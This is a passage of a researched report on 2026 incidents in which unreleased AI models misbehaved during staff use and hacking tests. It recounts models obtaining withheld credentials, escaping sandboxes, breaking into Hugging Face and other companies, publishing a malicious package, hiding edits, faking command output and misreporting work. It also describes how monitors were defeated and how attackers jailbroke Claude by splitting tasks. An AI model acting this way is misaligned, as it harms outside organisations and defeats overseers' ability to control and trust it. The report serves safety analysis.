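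Epoch's test is compatible with METR's estimate, because a company can double its speed even if no model can do research alone. If researchers choose the ideas and agents do most of the coding, the company gets faster programming without depending on the agents' judgement. It would also be a mistake to treat Epoch's 15% as a stable limit, because the test used one human invention and two public models, and by October staff at both companies had stronger models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

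This evidence suggests that dangerous capabilities are first used inside the developer, but it is incomplete. Anthropic treats rapid acceleration of AI research as a serious risk and was already experiencing some of it when METR visited. But staff use released and unreleased models together, and METR's public figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from the unreleased ones.

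## What went wrong when staff worked with unreleased models?

The best-documented problems with unreleased models involve agents that broke rules to finish a task. Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew its long-running model from staff after similar behaviour. Both companies had tested their models first, but the tests missed the worst behaviour.

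### The check on Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools, where agents can run commands with little supervision, during the 24-hour check by specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). It worried that a misaligned version could act against the company from inside its own systems.

Besides replaying real coding requests and tempting the model to steal its weights, the specialists ran an automated audit, in which another AI model invents situations and looks for bad behaviour. They repeated the audit while suppressing the model's internal signs that it suspected a test. They also measured skills that would help a model deceive its developer, such as evading a monitor or reasoning without writing it down, and checked whether the model deliberately did poorly on tests of dangerous capabilities.

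The results were mostly reassuring. The model refused to help steal its weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys, even under pressure. In one test, it received malicious instructions and told the user about them instead of following them. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

The check found some warning signs. The snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret task without a monitor noticing. It was also sometimes dishonest, inventing steps it had not carried out or handing in proofs it knew were wrong. But the check gave little idea of how far the model would go when something blocked it during real work.

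### What the model did

Some of the incidents were destructive accidents. A researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results, and the model shut down all similar evaluations, including those of other staff, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another early version prepared technical material for an employee and posted it on a public web page, which the employee had not wanted.

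Other incidents involved hacking skills. Early model versions searched for passwords and other credentials, and in several cases obtained ones that Anthropic had withheld, including credentials for messaging services and for the system that stores the company's code. They also edited files without permission. Occasionally a model did these things after the software had warned it not to work around an obstacle.

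In a few cases the model also tried to hide what it had done. One version came across the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, didn't report this, and reasoned that its final answer should not look too accurate. Another kept its unauthorised edits out of the record of changes. A third acknowledged that the software had been right to block it from gaining extra permissions, then disguised a second attempt, which was also blocked. When researchers examined the model's internal activity during these episodes, they found patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where its written reasoning was ambiguous.

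Early versions could be dishonest about security work too. When asked to find flaws in software, they occasionally inserted flaws and reported them as if they had already been there. Anthropic saw this only inside a sandbox, never in software that anyone used.

### How often it happened

Anthropic published rates for several kinds of behaviour. An episode is one practice task in training. A completion is a single output, so a long working session contains many of them.

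| Behaviour | Setting | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining more access after being blocked | Training | About 0.2% of episodes |
| Trying to get past network limits to find a shortcut | Training | About 0.05% of episodes, with success in about 0.01% |
| Trying to get round a restriction | Staff use | Below 0.01% of completions |
| Starting another agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Staff use | Below 0.01% of completions |
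| Clear dishonesty | Staff use | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Staff use | Below 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Staff use | Below one in a million coding sessions |

These rates are low, but heavy use can produce many cases. If staff generated ten million completions, a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 attempts to get around a restriction. Most would be harmless, since Anthropic found that these attempts were never subtle and often failed.

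The rates for staff use also depend on what the company's monitoring caught. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate report on the danger from the model's misbehaviour, explains that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, read records of staff sessions afterwards and flagged suspicious ones. Researchers then reviewed around 50 cases a week by hand. This system could not stop an action in progress, and it did not cover all use.

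Anthropic tested the monitor on seven real records that staff had picked out for reckless behaviour or security risks. The version in use when staff first got Mythos Preview caught six, and a later version caught five. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system, and the best strategy got past it almost every time. The model also twice mass-deleted computing jobs by accident. The monitor's first stage flagged both incidents, but a later filter kept them from reaching the researchers. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ones, though nothing suggests they are many times higher.

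### The final version

Anthropic responded to what staff had seen by adding training tasks that penalised the model for giving itself extra permissions, taking destructive shortcuts and doing far more than the user had asked. Some tasks began with the misbehaviour already under way, to teach the model to admit what had gone wrong and avoid making it worse. The company didn't copy the situations in which the incidents had occurred, so any improvement in those situations would mean the model had learned something more general.

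The final version behaved better than earlier ones. Anthropic found no clear cover-ups and no misbehaviour as severe as before. Staff most often complained that it kept working on a task when it should have stopped to ask a person. It still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, and it very occasionally put confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open.

The absence of cover-ups in the final version is weaker evidence than it looks, because cover-ups were already rare. If the early versions had covered something up once in a million sessions, and staff had run 500,000 sessions with the final version, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no cover-ups even if the new training had changed nothing. The evidence that the model became less reckless is stronger, because recklessness was more common.

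### Why the check missed the worst behaviour

Anthropic admitted that when it first gave staff the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. It ultimately considered the risk manageable, but called this kind of surprise a concerning precedent.

The company gave three reasons for the failure. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to occur in long working sessions, which the automated audit could not imitate convincingly. Restricting the model to a small group made the check safer but exposed the model to far fewer kinds of work than company-wide use would have. The testers also had only a day, so they concentrated on the most blatant failures.

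Even a much larger check would probably have missed behaviour this rare. If the testers had collected 100,000 completions, a behaviour with a rate of 0.0002% would have had only an 18% chance of appearing at least once. More tests of the same kind would have helped only partly, because the rate also depends on the setting. A model can't work around a missing password or a broken tool in tests that don't include one.

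Before the check, Anthropic had seen the model take similar shortcuts in training, but could not tell whether this would carry over to real work. Staff use showed how serious the behaviour could become on the company's own systems.

The way staff used Mythos Preview raised the risk further. In tests of its behaviour, every version appeared safer than Opus 4.6, and employees began giving it more permissions and checking on it less often. If a model misbehaves half as often per task but does ten times as many tasks unsupervised, it causes five times as many incidents. Anthropic could therefore call Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and probably its riskiest. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places.

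Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) criticise that comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In their view, climbers choose to take the risk, whereas people who depend on AI systems are more like passengers on a plane. They conclude that testing before deployment is still necessary but can't be the main means of control. They would put more weight on giving access in stages, monitoring models as they work and responding quickly to incidents.

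The case supports monitoring models at work, but monitoring means letting a model misbehave at least once. That is acceptable only if someone can undo the damage, as when staff restart a cancelled evaluation. For harms that nobody can reverse, such as leaked model weights, even a coarse check in advance is still better protection. Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with trial runs on earlier snapshots and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

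### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a similar experience with the model that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It had given the model to a limited group of staff under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

In one case, OpenAI was evaluating the model internally on a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the training as it progressed. OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's internal messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions, which said to submit them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding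 a weakness in its sandbox, got out, and posted the submission.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-breaking entries credited the idea, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic that another company was testing on the same contest. Nobody was hurt, and the contest probably benefited, but OpenAI's model had published some of OpenAI's research against instructions.

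In another case, the model found that other systems had solved the problem it was working on and that their solutions were private. It tried to get those solutions from the system that scored the answers. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model found a way past it. The model disclosed what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, so it was at least not trying to deceive the user.

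OpenAI concluded from the second case that a monitor for a model that works for days has to track where the model's actions are leading. Most safeguards for agents judge one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable even when the sequence as a whole was not.

Because of incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, and found that doing better on them also led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and trained this one to remember them. Finally, it built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to look more closely, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

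OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. That rating was too low for some cases. In one, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine it was using, and failed only because the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to colleagues.

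The replay was also a fairly easy test. OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same incidents, so good results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI published no catch rate, and the model may not have attempted the same thing again.

OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, after several weeks, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but the record is short and covers only a small group of users.

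### How much the two cases prove

In both cases, real use revealed more than the tests had, and the company responded before the public could use the model. But some of the most striking incidents happened during tests rather than ordinary staff work. OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox in an internal evaluation, and Mythos Preview sent its message from a sandbox it had been told to escape. The credentials, the cancelled evaluations and the leaked technical material are better examples of what goes wrong when staff use a model for their work.

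The known harm from these events was small. METR's broader *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, 13 of them involving Mythos Preview. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all.

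It is also reassuring that Anthropic was fairly confident the model had no hidden goal and was trying to do what users had asked, though by unacceptable means. As Redwood Research summarises the argument, the assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. Anthropic supports this partly with tests in which Mythos Preview was bad at keeping secrets. For instance, it could not reliably protect a password over a long conversation, even when told never to reveal it.

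Two problems make this less certain. Anthropic has tested its auditing methods in four exercises on models it deliberately trained to misbehave. In the most recent, the audit missed the problem, although the monitoring of staff use caught it. A technical error also exposed Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the software that rewarded the model during about 8% of its reinforcement learning. This could have taught the model to make its reasoning look good, which would make that reasoning less useful as evidence.

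A model with no hidden goal can still endanger a company's security while trying to finish its work. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model could take an extreme shortcut that left a permanent security hole, or set up an unmonitored copy of itself just to get around a limit on its permissions.

Later models had similar problems. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions when acting for its users. In one case, it tried to pass its code off as a person's work to avoid a second review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August report lists a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were not monitored, a failure of supervision as well as training. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing intrusions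 during security tests.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers, who chose what to count as significant and had commercial reasons to present the problems as solved. But both developers also published embarrassing details that outsiders could not have discovered. METR relied mostly on the same public accounts and could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to notice or report, so the published cases are a minimum.

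The sandbox escapes and the theft of credentials are evidence for the claim about dangerous capabilities, unlike accidents such as the cancelled evaluations. Both were hacking and had real, though minor, effects while the developer was running the model.

It is harder to show that no customer had a model that could do the same. Some outside pilot users had early versions of Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that the launch partners got access well before April 7. Without dates for the incidents or the pilot, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic was still the only user when the model first broke out of a sandbox. The pilot users reported no serious incidents, which suggests that the trouble appeared inside Anthropic first, but the pilot users also used the model much less. OpenAI did not date its model's escape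 either. If it happened after April 7, Anthropic's partners already had a model that could escape from a sandbox.

The two cases are therefore good evidence for part of the argument. They show that an unreleased model can use hacking skills on real systems during ordinary work, without a malicious user, and that a developer with heavy internal use will see even very rare misbehaviour. They are weaker evidence that these skills had their first real effects inside the company. Because both cases concern only hacking, they give no reason to expect the same of a model's ability to help make biological weapons.

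## What happened when developers tested models for hacking ability?

Hacking tests have led to the most serious known incidents involving unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. How much these incidents support the claim about dangerous capabilities depends partly on which of the models customers already had and whether the hacking needed any new ability.

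### What the tests were meant to find

Developers test models for hacking before release to learn what safeguards to build. Many of the tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a computer and find secret text (the flag) that the tester has hidden there. Anthropic started with 40 such challenges in February 2025 and has since added more, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using a model to hack.

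Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, and it also changed its own security practices. In early April, it put security ahead of other work and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did so partly because well-resourced attackers might try to steal the model. Anthropic also used its models to look for weaknesses in its own sandboxes.

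Test scores can understate a model's ability, as they did for Mythos Preview, or overstate it, because a practice target may be easier to attack than a company with its own security team. Even the strongest models fail many tests. OpenAI uses a benchmark, ExploitGym, with 898 tasks in which a model must turn a particular software flaw into a working attack. Before the July incident, 198 of them remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow the attack, and this contributed to the incident.

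### Warning signs in May and June

OpenAI trains and tests many models in sandboxes without direct internet access. In early 2026, agents in these sandboxes could still download software packages from a shared internal server. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the agents learned to use that server for other purposes.

On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get onto the internet through the package server and failed. On May 12, another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. From May 13, more agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through the server.

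By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the server, partly by using what others had posted. On the same day, agents in an unrelated OpenAI research project found Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had exposed online. The agents used them to create a repository and set up a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face's site. This happened more than six weeks before the July attack, and OpenAI has no evidence that it contributed to the attack.

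Several people at OpenAI saw parts of this. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. A security alert the next day led staff to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed the server by using it heavily. Staff then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and allowed hacking tests to resume on July 7.

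The rebuild erased the message board, but the leaders handling the problem hadn't understood what the board was or why it mattered. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff had treated the episode as a fault in one server. They closed the route the agents had used, then restarted the same kind of test with a model that had learned to look for such routes.

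### The attack on Hugging Face

The new tests involved tens of thousands of agents. On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board. The next day they broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for later attacks. Modal's own platform remained secure.

On July 10, an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the other agents. The main intrusion began on July 11, when agents used the credentials and unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By July 13 they had run code on 41 server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging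 Face's databases and internal messaging. Hugging Face then cut them off.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. A day later, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI got an alert about suspicious activity in its own research systems, which its agents were attacking separately. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had already replaced some of these credentials after the attack.

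OpenAI therefore learned of its role a week after the intrusion ended, and only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI. It made this public on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that this was a day after OpenAI described the separate sandbox escape by its long-running model.

### Which models took part

OpenAI changed its description of the main model. Its first public account attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" (OpenAI, 2026), which suggested that customers would soon get the second model. On July 28, the company said this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Fortune (2026) noted that the update addressed concerns raised by the first account's vague wording.

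The August technical report describes the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A few staff used it for research. The prototype found most of the routes into Hugging Face, while GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated an attack that the prototype had developed, and others copied small amounts of private data. Both models ran without the filters used in customers' versions.

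The later attack on OpenAI's own systems also involved another internal-only model. It belonged to the same family as the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra but was trained differently after the first stage.

### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The prototype powered roughly 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

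The investigators also explained why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents with impossible tasks quickly found a way to work out the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would check how they got each flag. They spent days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and broke in mainly to find out how it worked. OpenAI's first account had said they were after the solutions.

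OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had.

Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved prompted much of the discussion on the agents' message board. They made up only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

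Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasoned it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Their decisions were far from independent, since most of the agents were copies of one model reading the same messages.

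The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, the investigators found commands whose displayed text or output was fake. The agents' reasoning suggested that the fakes were meant to deceive the automated scorer, not people, and the cases found were small trials. Such falsification is still a serious problem for anyone who relies on these records to monitor a model.

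Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though that model had taken part in the attack. They found several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues reported that it had removed nothing important beyond what they noted. The main numbers are probably sound, but explanations of the agents' reasoning are less certain.

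### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and found three incidents within a day. In August, while preparing material for METR, it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

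All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular, a company that designs security evaluations. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

The earliest case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in the test software kept it running. It tried to stop seven more times. Eventually it found an outside organisation's machine, used a password stored there to take control of it, and read one person's private information.

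In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as its fictional target's. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried many providers, looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter that company's database.

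The remaining case involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its target shut down after 24 hours, the model searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's systems. It stopped after recognising the company's name. Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign, but when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

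The first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer doing 10,000 such runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one incident. The actual chance depends heavily on which test environments have faults.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. A letter published by the office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that the earliest case then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company would ever have found the incidents without OpenAI's disclosure. The January case went undetected for about seven months.

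### Which incidents happened before release?

An incident during a test did not necessarily happen before customers had the model. The table compares the dates.

| Model | When it hacked a real system | What outsiders had at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | January 2026 | Nothing: general release followed in February |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Probably April 2026 | Unclear: general release was also in April |
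| Claude Mythos 5 | Before July 24, 2026 | Unclear: limited release was on June 9 |
| Anthropic's research model | Apparently June 2026 | No access to this model, but perhaps to Mythos 5 |
| OpenAI's research prototype | July 2026 | No access to this model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 11 to 13, 2026 | General release, since July 9 |

Only the January incident clearly happened before the general release of a model that customers later received. Anthropic said that the earliest incidents it had found in July dated from April, and Opus 4.7 was the oldest model involved. Without exact dates, it is unclear whether the attack by Opus 4.7 came before or after the model's release.

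The timing of Mythos 5's hacking is even less certain. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists July 30, but that is when Anthropic announced the incidents. The hacking could have happened before the limited release or up to six weeks after it. The date for the research model is also indirect, because it comes from the model's reasoning, which raised the possibility that the "real date" was June 2026.

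The Hugging Face attack partly supports the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol's part in it doesn't, because the model had been on general sale for two days when the intrusion began, and selected partners had used it for longer. But the prototype carried out most of the attack, and no customer ever had access to it. OpenAI called the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

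Anthropic's partners may have had a model capable of a similar attack. They had been using Mythos Preview since April and Mythos 5 since June, both with hacking abilities that the public versions lacked. But breaking into systems is a different ability from organising hundreds of agents to do so, and the prototype's training had emphasised this kind of cooperation. The attack is therefore good evidence that large, coordinated hacking by AI agents first had real effects inside a developer, but weaker evidence that AI hacking in general did.

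The date of the January case is clear, but the hacking was simple. In the incidents found in July, Claude relied on basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and the early version of Opus 4.6 used a password it had found in a file. An older public model might have done the same. The unreleased model did damage during a test, but probably not with a new capability, since criminals were already using AI in their attacks by then.

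Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. According to Axios, Meta said that its model hacked real systems during testing before deployment. A public model may already have been able to do the same. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. That case supports the claim only if customers did not yet have a model as good at hacking.

### Does a test count as deployment?

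Testing a model for hacking ability does not count as internal use under Kwon and Casper's definition, because a test is not useful work for the company. The broader definition by Stix and colleagues could include it.

Companies had watched their staff's use of models more closely than they watched tests. OpenAI had monitored models' written reasoning mainly during internal coding. Anthropic's security work in the spring covered internal agents but missed evaluations, particularly those in environments built by other companies. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterward. Yet hacking tests were dangerous because the models were told to attack something, ran without filters and could keep going for a day or more.

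Wijk and colleagues tried to find out whether the models in the Hugging Face attack were internally deployed or used only for testing. OpenAI told them that the prototype was a research model not intended for production. As they understood it, OpenAI had not built the prototype specifically to misbehave. OpenAI redacted some context about how it trained and used the model. A few staff did research with the prototype, so it may have met some definitions of deployment even before the tests began.

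There are good reasons to treat testing separately from deployment. A model that attacks a computer in a hacking test is doing what the tester asked, at least while it stays inside the test, and it may behave very differently at ordinary work. When OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the instructions and software that customers get, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure outside the task. If every test counted as deployment, a company could also have to show that a model was safe before running the tests that reveal whether it is.

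A rule could avoid that problem by depending on what the model can do and what systems it might reach, rather than on whether anyone is using it for work. A hacking test would then need strong isolation and live monitoring from the start, while a maths test on a weak model would not. Whether the test counts as internal use doesn't affect the claim about dangerous capabilities, because the developer was running the model and Hugging Face suffered the intrusion either way.

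### Ability, alignment or isolation?

Poor isolation is the simplest explanation for Anthropic's incidents. The machines were meant to be offline but were not, so the models did not need to break out of anything. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the machines had been offline.

OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct access to the internet, but the agents got past this by finding previously unknown flaws. A less capable model would probably have stayed inside. But the isolation was also weaker than it should have been, because thousands of agents shared one server and could see traces of each other's activity. When OpenAI let the tests resume, it had known for days that agents could take over that server.

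Hacking ability therefore mattered much more in the Hugging Face attack than in Anthropic's cases. It also determines how strong a model's isolation must be. A sandbox that was adequate for 2025 models may not contain a model that can find new flaws in it.

Neither ability nor isolation explains why the models kept going. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. By September, it had changed its view and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

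The best evidence comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had seen during the incident, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. So it could recognise a real system, but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

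The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but was no less likely to continue. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that it had reached a live host on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. With Opus 4.7, more proof that the company was real had little effect, but a notice forbidding access cut the model's rate of contact with the company's systems from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.

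These replays begin partway through a transcript, when the model has already started misbehaving, which may make it more likely to continue. They are therefore better at showing what changes a model's behaviour than at predicting how often it would misbehave from a fresh start.

Training may be one reason models crossed boundaries. OpenAI found that its prototype had sometimes earned rewards in training by breaking into parts of its environment to get an answer, and that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in those simulations, so the training probably made a large difference. However, Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos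 5's biased reasoning.

The design of the tests made matters worse. In the Hugging Face attack and at least two of Anthropic's incidents, models began looking elsewhere when they had no legitimate way to succeed. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit. When researchers replayed the research model's case and gave it a way to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of finding its target gone. A working exit would have been a simple safeguard. Anthropic now asks testers to check that each task is solvable, verify the isolation before every test, and state which systems are off limits.

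Later models behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Monitoring can compensate for some failures of isolation and alignment. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents.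 But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

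## Have customers or outside testers ever been first?

Customers have been first at least once, in hacking, which is the ability that matters most in the known incidents. In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a state-sponsored group was using Claude to break into organisations, about four months before the earliest known break-in by a model that its own developer was running. The evidence from outside testers is more mixed.

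### Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The chatbot soon threatened people who had published its hidden instructions, and it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft blamed long conversations and limited them to five exchanges. On March 14, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4.

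OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 the previous August, so the two companies had months to notice this behaviour, but it is unclear whether they did. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be impossible to discover in the lab. Microsoft had also written its own instructions for the model and connected it to a search engine, so OpenAI's staff may never have used the same set-up.

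The episode is the best early example of the public seeing a model's bad behaviour first. But it doesn't count against the claim, because a chatbot can insult people without having any dangerous capability.

### The espionage campaign

The 2025 campaign is much stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

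The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The software divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning for flaws, testing passwords or sorting stolen data, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences.

People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a flaw and write an attack, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention. In a case Anthropic found that June, people had still directed the work closely.

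Anthropic did not name the model version. The strongest Claude model on sale at the time, Opus 4.1, was about six weeks old. Anthropic had already tested its models on hacking exercises, so it had probably seen many of the separate skills in closed tests. But when it later searched its records for intrusions that occurred during its own hacking tests, the earliest one it found was from January 2026.

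One reason for caution is that nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Another is that Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The attackers also relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

As far as is publicly known, the campaign is a counterexample to the claim for hacking that people direct. This holds even if the dangerous capability belonged to the attackers' software and not to the model, because the claim is about who first uses a capability on real targets, and customers can build things around a model that its developer never tried.

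### Software flaws found with public models

Outside researchers have also used models that anyone could buy to find serious software flaws. The best-known case is in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. According to a timeline quoted by Willison, researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw on August 19, 2026, using Google's Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-5.6 Sol and a tool of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general release for 41 days.

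Within two more days, the researchers had shown that an attacker without a password could run commands on sites built with Drupal or WordPress. They told the PHP team on August 24. On October 20, news of the flaws leaked, and Calif, another security firm that had reported them, mistakenly published a video of its attack. Working attacks were circulating before anyone could install the fix, which came out on October 21. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

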